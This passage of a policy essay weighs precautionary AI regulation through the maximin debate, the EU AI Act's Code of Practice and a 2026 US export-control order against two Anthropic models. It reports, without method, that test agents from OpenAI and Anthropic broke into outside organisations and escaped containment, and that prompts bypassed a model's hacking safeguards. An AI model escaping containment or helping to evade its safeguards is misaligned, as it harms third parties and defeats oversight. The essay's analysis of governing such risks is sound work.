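The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. When the California report came out, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* noted. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Developers may also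 be able to meet SB 53's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, if the Office of Emergency Services approves it.

### Can a government act on a risk it cannot measure?

The argument over evidence had started before the veto. In July 2024, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, challenged the use of extinction forecasts in lawmaking. Their article, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, came out in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They examined three ways of estimating the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Past frequencies don't help, because no comparable events exist. Theory doesn't help either, because AI researchers have no equivalent of the physics that lets astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster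 who does well on ordinary questions may still be bad at predicting rare events, where almost nobody has a track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI based on such numbers. They preferred policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two could not be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it.

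Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied to them in September, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, objected to their premise that governments must not restrict freedom on the basis of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. He thought this premise would invalidate a great many existing laws. He argued that governments already regulate pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and should do the same with AI.

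Tokson relied on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive for a danger that is uncertain in Knight's sense, meaning that its probability can't be estimated. He argued that maximin justifies a regulation if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", and he called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

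### Maximin with numbers

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a rule against it would cause a loss of 10, and the probability of the catastrophe without the rule is *p*. We can choose whether to adopt the rule by comparing expected losses, which weight each possible loss by its probability. Maximin compares only the worst cases.

| Policy | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
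| No rule | 1,000*p* | 1,000 |
| A rule that removes the danger | 10 | 10 |
| A rule that halves the probability | 10 + 500*p* | 1,010 |

A rule that removes the danger has the lower expected loss if 1,000*p* is greater than 10, which means *p* is above 1 per cent. Under maximin, the rule is the better choice however small *p* is, because its worst case is a loss of 10 rather than 1,000. This would be true even if the rule itself caused a loss of 999.

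If the rule only halves the probability, its expected loss is lower when 1,000*p* is greater than 10 + 500*p*, which means *p* must be above 2 per cent. Under maximin, the rule is now the worse choice at every probability, because the catastrophe can still happen and the rule would then add 10 to the loss of 1,000.

This is a serious problem for Tokson because SB 1047 was a rule of the second kind. It required reasonable care, which could not have guaranteed that no catastrophe would occur. Applied strictly, maximin would have counted against the bill he was defending. Maximin supports measures that eliminate the danger, such as a ban that everyone obeys, or that make the catastrophe smaller. For instance, a rule that cut the damage from 1,000 to 500 would pass because its worst case would be 510.

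Tokson could repair the argument by applying maximin to probabilities instead of outcomes, an approach that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. Suppose that the experts' estimates of *p* run from 0.1 to 10 per cent. At the most pessimistic estimate, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100, while the rule that halves the danger has an expected loss of 10 + 50, or 60, so the rule is better. But this version again depends on a number, because someone must decide which pessimistic estimates to take seriously. The rule passes only if the highest of those estimates is above 2 per cent.

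Forecasters disagree about which side of such a threshold the true probability falls on. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38 per cent. With the costs in this example, the experts' figure would justify either rule and the superforecasters' figure would justify neither. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the numbers are too unreliable to settle policy. But it doesn't mean the government should do nothing, because that choice also relies on an assumption about *p*.

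Tokson suggested estimating the probability by multiplying the chances that people build AI more capable than themselves, that it does not share human aims, and that humanity then dies out. He proposed earlier breakthroughs, misbehaving AI systems and extinct species as rough guides. Chances of 50, 20 and 50 per cent would give 5 per cent overall. Halving each chance would lower the result to about 0.6 per cent. The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the total.

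He also wrote that a majority of AI experts in a survey put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. He may have meant a large survey published in January 2024, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers did so, depending on how the question was worded. If so, only one version of the question produced a majority.

### How low should the bar be?

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a more modest claim than Tokson. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

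The worked example leads to the same principle. A rule that removes the danger is worth having when *p* exceeds the cost of the rule divided by the cost of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe costs a million units instead of 1,000, the threshold falls from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. Price wants the threshold for extinction to be lower still. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. However, the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and it is unclear whether the limit for AI should apply to each model, each year or the whole technology.

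Price uses the same reasoning to assign the burden of proof. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Dismissing a real threat of extinction would be far worse than worrying about a false one, so he thinks people who want to set the threat aside need the stronger case. The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities AI experts give are "very far from tiny". That reply depends on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, though Price needs them only to be roughly right. His argument is a good reason not to ignore the problem, but it helps less in choosing a law, since taking a risk seriously might mean anything from a reporting duty to a ban.

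Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how researchers arrive at such probabilities. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common in these papers, and the reviewers argue that such figures create an "aura of perceived objectivity" and imply that someone must act. They found that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. They conclude that policymakers should not prioritise these scenarios, and criticise SB 1047 for its "distinctly alarmist" framing.

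Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A government can learn little about the danger from a badly argued estimate, so such an estimate is no reason to think the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish outside the two databases, so the sample does not represent the whole debate. Many of the papers they criticise concern conscious machines or a sudden leap to superintelligence, neither of which appeared in SB 1047's list of harms.

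Both sides of the dispute over SB 1047 argued mostly about extinction, although the bill would have covered much smaller disasters, such as an attack that did $500 million in damage. Evidence about harm on that scale is easier to get than evidence about extinction, because testers can check whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work or breaks into a well-protected computer. These tests do not show how likely an attack is, but a court could use them to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

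## The precautionary principle in the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

California only requires developers to explain their practices. The European Union also lets regulators test a model and demand its withdrawal, and the code of practice that accompanies its rules explicitly invokes the precautionary principle. Developers set their own level of acceptable risk, however, and mainly for that reason the rules are milder than McNeil (2026) suggested in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, which counted them among the most aggressive that the technology industry had yet faced.

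### The Commission's communication of 2000

*Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, would use the principle. It is guidance, not law. It followed disputes over mad cow disease and hormone-treated beef, and it covers the environment and the health of people, animals and plants.

Under the communication, regulators may invoke the principle when the scientific evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain. They also need a preliminary scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern, as IATP's *IFT Daily News* (2000) reported. This requires identifying the possible harm and examining what is known about it.

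Suppose early animal tests suggest that a plastic softener used in toys may harm children. Regulators could order the toys off the market, an example of precaution that also appears in *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary. The order must be proportionate, so a ban is justified only if a milder measure, such as a warning label, would not give children the level of protection the EU has chosen. Regulators must also treat similar products alike and compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, counting public health as well as money. The order is provisional, and regulators keep it under review as new evidence comes in. They can make the manufacturer responsible for producing that evidence.

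Makers of medicines and pesticides have to show that their products are safe before they can sell them. For most other goods, the Commission's communication proposed deciding case by case whether to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The Commission treated the acceptable level of risk as a political question. *Analyse de la Communication de la Commission européenne de février 2000* (Boy, Charlier and Rainelli, 2001) likewise describes a decision that rests on science but requires a public debate about how much risk to accept.

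### The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition would cover an engineered epidemic as well as harms far short of a catastrophe.

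The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. A developer using 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach that threshold in about 29 days. California's threshold is ten times as high.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and may then argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are comparable. This power addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047's size threshold overlooks small but dangerous models.

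Developers of these models have four main duties: to test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using them; to report serious incidents; and to protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027.

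The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

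### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The Act says little about how to assess a systemic risk. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote at the European Commission's request. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the Act in some other way. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

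The frontier developer in the epidemic example, whose model is good at solving laboratory problems, would go through the following steps if it signed.

1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also search for others, using evidence such as past incidents and near misses. For each risk it writes scenarios, and one of these might describe an amateur who uses the model to get past the steps where amateurs normally fail.

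2. **Analyse them.** The developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model and works out how each scenario could unfold. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a range of percentages, but a word such as "moderate" or "critical" is also acceptable. This is realistic about uncertainty in Knight's sense, though it also lets a developer avoid any figure that outsiders could check.

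3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The developer compares the results with tiers of risk that it has defined in advance. These are capability thresholds by another name, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The developer must also leave a safety margin, in case its tests have underestimated the model or users find a way round the safeguards. Say a tier begins at a score of 80 per cent on a test of laboratory skill, and the model scores 72. If better prompting has added up to 10 points to the scores of earlier models, the true figure could be 82, so the developer should treat the tier as reached.

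4. **Proceed or stop.** The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold the model back, restrict it or recall it.

5. **Report the decision.** The developer sends the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a detailed justification. It must name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, supply random samples from its tests, and either include any reports by independent evaluators or justify going without them. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

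### What the precautionary passage requires

In the Code's preamble, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk. They therefore agree that "extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" should help identify risks.

This passage obliges a signatory to do little. When it lists the risks, it must consider where current trends are leading as well as what its model can do today. The passage is one of the Code's recitals, which guide how the commitments are read but do not add to them. One of the commitments applies the same idea by requiring developers to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

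The wording closely follows the Commission's earlier account of precaution. EUR-Lex's summary of the 2000 communication also starts from scientific data that do not permit a complete evaluation, but the possible response it describes is to stop a product's distribution or withdraw it. Under the Code, the response is to make a forecast, which is useful but closer to anticipatory governance than to precaution.

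Other parts of the Code are more precautionary, though they do not use the word. The safety margin makes doubt count against the developer, as does the rule that a developer may proceed only after finding the risks acceptable. Another recital says that developers will often need to use the most advanced methods of assessment and protection, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with simpler ones.

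### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, the developer sets the acceptable level of risk. It has to justify its choice to the AI Office, but neither the Act nor the Code imposes a limit. The 2000 communication, by contrast, left that judgement to public authorities.

There are practical reasons to let developers set their own risk limits. No agreed limit existed in 2025, developers know their own models best, and a fixed figure might soon have become obsolete. But developers do this badly. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies five months after the Code appeared, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

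The developer is also the first to judge the evidence. The AI Office may disagree, since following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can test the model itself if the developer's documents are inadequate. But the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concerns. The burden of proof therefore starts with the developer and moves to the Commission once the developer has made its case.

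The Commission can keep a model off the market before it has harmed anyone. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Next Web reports that it can also demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. But developers do not need permission to launch a model, unlike companies that want to sell a new medicine in the EU. A signatory may deliver its report on the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it has supplied an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

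The rules can therefore fairly be called precautionary in their early stages. A model's size alone triggers the duties, even without evidence that the model is dangerous, and the developer has to justify a release beforehand. The later stages are less precautionary, because the developer chooses the standard and the Commission has to find fault with the result. Even so, the rules are considerably stronger than SB 53, which gives California's attorney general no power to challenge a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

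### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has started by requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August; Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

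In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the two companies' agents broke into outside organisations over the summer. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report.

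It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, which all happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Both sides can find support in the text, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market but also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development.

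Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a compromise offered by a Commission official, who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped from the test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading would let the Commission pursue OpenAI, but it would make the Act reactive where precaution matters most, because a developer's legal duty to contain a model under test would begin only once containment had failed. The reading also fits poorly with the Code, whose signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout development.

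OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, published by the French technology site KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined either company.

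Virkkunen has taken a stricter line in public. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. In September, OpenAI had done something close to what she opposed when it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking and launched it two days later. If the Commission had "only sent requests for information" by December, it had not used its power to restrict a model in that case.

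Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the Commission has reasons to be careful. It regards informal technical discussions with developers as its first tool for checking compliance. A formal case could also worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Staffing, and what the Delphi panel expected

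The AI Office may also lack the people to do more. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

Experts had anticipated this problem in the Policy Delphi that Ojanen and colleagues ran in 2024. In the first round, held in April and May, 22 people rated statements about the future of AI governance from 1 to 5, separately for probability and desirability, and gave their reasons. The researchers then wrote a shorter second round about specific policies. It drew 19 responses, 12 of them from people who had taken part in the first round.

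Ojanen and colleagues shared only general findings with panellists and let new experts join. A conventional Delphi would have shown panellists the detailed results and asked them to reconsider, to try to reach agreement.

| Topic | Response |
|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% thought this likely or very likely |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models within a few years | 46% thought this unlikely or very unlikely; 48% thought it desirable |
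| The EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice | 80% disagreed |
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 84% thought this important for keeping the rules up to date |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology | 61% thought this important for the same purpose |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 50% thought these important for the same purpose |

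The AI Office's cautious start suggests that the panel was sensible to prefer enforcement to clever drafting. The panel's hostility to self-regulation is also relevant to the Code, which lets signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the panel answered about a year before the Code appeared, and the question grouped codes of practice with technical standards and conformity assessments, so the panel was not judging this particular Code.

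Most questions in the second round received only 18 or 19 answers, so one person changes a percentage by about 5 points. The study also measured consensus by adding neighbouring answers together. It reported "high" consensus that severe restrictions on larger models were neutral to unlikely, but half of the people counted in that consensus had chosen the neutral answer.

### Can risk management deal with the unforeseen?

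Bronwyn Howell thinks the EU's whole approach is mistaken and that a larger AI Office would not fix it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. She argues that risk management suited older software, which engineers built to behave precisely, whereas generative AI is built to produce endlessly varied output and is used in societies that nobody fully understands. Howell concludes that regulators cannot prevent harm from outcomes that no one can know in advance. She considers some harm inevitable while society learns, so she would prefer rules for particular uses and better ways of compensating victims, such as insurance.

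Howell's argument is strongest against the Code's second step, because a developer that estimates the probability of an unprecedented disaster may be presenting a guess as a measurement. But she doesn't distinguish harms whose probability is unknown from harms that nobody has thought of. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, but people have foreseen one and can test whether a model would help an amateur with the laboratory work. The Code's four compulsory risks are all of this kind. Her objection applies fully only to harms that nobody has foreseen.

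The EU's rules do not depend on a single forecast. Developers have to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. Signatories of the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counting from when they learn that their model was involved. Signatories must also revise their risk assessments if an incident or a near miss undermines them, so a harm that nobody foresaw should be included in the next assessment.

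This works if the first instance is small enough to survive. The same is true of Howell's alternative because, as Beck argued, compensation comes too late after a catastrophe. The Code has an advantage because near misses count as evidence, so a developer does not have to wait for a loss.

It still depends on somebody recognising the near miss, because people are unlikely to revise a risk assessment over a warning they did not recognise. If the Code's five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July, five days after working out that its agents were probably responsible. The warnings of May and June had been a better opportunity to learn, but they did not lead OpenAI's staff to stop the test.

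## The US export-control order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. It had no law made for ordering AI models off the market, and instead used export controls, the rules on what goods and technology Americans may send abroad. The European Commission does have a legal power to order a model off the market, but has been slow to use it.

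### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. The US government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

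Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could bypass the safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. On Friday 12 June Dario Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to a source familiar with the company cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

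At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He wrote that the company needed a licence, "until further notice", to export either model or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had disabled both models for all users by midnight.

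Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)) to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

### How a rule about foreigners closed the models to everyone

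An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. The Commerce Department normally adds items to its control list by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, effective immediately, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

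The controls also apply inside the United States. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees as well as customers abroad.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking people when they logged in would not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a foreign employee might use a sales or programming tool that passed requests to Fable 5 automatically. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the service running for some American customers.

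It is doubtful that export law covers this kind of access. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Commerce Department's 2016 explanation that potential access does not count as a release. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

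One argument for the order is that a foreign rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has itself warned about. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that some answers might count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items such as hacking tools. But that would justify controls only on those answers, and Lutnick's order covered every use of the models, including harmless ones. To justify a complete ban, Rozenshtein writes, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

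Lutnick also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, but his order barred foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic, facing immediate penalties, had complied without waiting for a judge to decide whether the order was lawful.

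### What the government disclosed, and what it asked for

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, though reporters obtained copies. In it, Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would acquire or deploy the models. He did not explain what those users could do with the models or what evidence he had.

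Officials gave further reasons to the press, mostly anonymously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that a trusted partner had found a serious bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this when they discussed the order. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) blamed the company's attitude.

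Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested the claim more thoroughly, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

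The central dispute is whether the bypass gave users the hacking abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked those abilities in full. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, denied this and named the models it had tested, whereas the government published nothing that outsiders could check. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the department's order were "extraordinarily strong".

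Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

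In a post about the decision, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American statute requires such approval, but an official had already told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. The order lasted 18 days and led to something close to an informal licensing system. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) complained that the two sides had settled "outside of public view".

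### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published a few weeks before the order, Narayanan and Kapoor described three signs of an extraordinary government intervention. Such a measure tends to restrict an activity because of expected harm rather than harm that has occurred, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government through unilateral powers such as executive orders. A measure need not show all three signs, but they argue that the more it shows, the stronger its justification should be.

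The June order was mostly a response to anticipated harm. Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail, and Anthropic knew of no case where such a failure had caused damage. If the suspected Chinese access did happen, the order was also partly a response to something that had already occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a precautionary measure more extraordinary when a milder one would work. The government could instead have given Anthropic time to train the new classifier, or limited the order to the countries named in the regulation that Lutnick cited.

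The burden fell largely on people who had done nothing wrong. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to a member of Parliament quoted by Nolan. Anthropic is less clearly blameless. It wasn't the attacker, but it had built and sold the safeguard in question, so it had more responsibility for a failure than a toolmaker has for a burglary. The order is hardest to defend for Mythos 5, because Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and the users of Mythos 5 were vetted defenders who already had access to its hacking abilities. The government's only reason to cut them off was the fear of foreign spies.

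The order also bypassed normal process, with no public comment, hearing or published finding. Congress had, however, authorised emergency controls on new technology in 2018. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models if Congress sets out a fair and transparent procedure. Rozenshtein fairly calls the letter "standardless", because it set no test the company could pass.

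All three marks therefore apply, each with some qualification. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands would eventually have to restrict access to hosted models as well as chips, and they prefer to invest in resilience. They had considered export controls on chips a modest intervention. Lutnick used the same body of law to intervene much more drastically when he applied it to a model already on sale.

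### The case for acting first

The strongest defence of the order is that a government cannot recall a dangerous ability once it has spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*, thinks critics of the order underrate this point. If officials wait until they are certain that a model gives attackers something new, they may act too late. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, puts the practical case for stopping the export first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. The government can end a mistaken suspension, although the suspension will still have done damage.

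The strength of this argument depends on how long the suspension lasts. Suppose the suspension does 1 unit of harm a day and the spread of a dangerous ability would do 1,000. An 18-day suspension is then justified if it has more than a 1.8 per cent chance of preventing that spread. That is a reasonable choice for an official who has just heard about a bypass and doesn't know what else it might unlock. A 180-day suspension would need a chance above 18 per cent, so the same official should want a quick answer and a date for reconsidering.

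The argument also assumes that the capability had not already spread. If a Chinese model could already do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's demonstration, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 achieved very little. Lutnick may not have known on 12 June whether one could, and Amodei's assurances came from an interested party. But testers could compare the models quickly, and the case for a blanket ban weakened each day the government produced no evidence of a larger danger.

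The government's speed also had drawbacks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Politicians in Britain and France took the episode as proof that their countries should not depend on American AI.

### Was it precaution?

The order was precautionary in the plain sense of the word, since Lutnick acted before anyone had settled the evidence. He also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to obtain permission, while the government did not have to demonstrate a danger.

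The order did not meet most of the criteria that the European Commission set in 2000 for precautionary measures. Lutnick did not publish a scientific evaluation, if he had one. It is also doubtful that officials treated similar products alike, because they planned no such controls on other models. They argued that none was as capable as Mythos, but other models shared the ability described in Amazon's report. The order applied "until further notice", with no date for a review. The government reconsidered within three weeks, though the order did not require it to.

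No one stated what evidence would end the restriction, either. While the models were offline, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A developer cannot show through testing that it has met such a condition. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, he wrote that he had considered "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He did not explain what had changed since 12 June.

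This vagueness makes it hard to rule out that politics influenced the order. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have helped the government rebut that suspicion.

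The order also seems inconsistent with the administration's general policy of reducing restrictions on AI. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that put the weights of some AI models on the export control list, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation. In an executive order in June 2026, the administration boasted of removing bureaucratic constraints on AI developers, and the accord that the White House signed with six companies that September was voluntary. A White House official told Axios that innovation was still the "number one priority" but that "our hands were tied".

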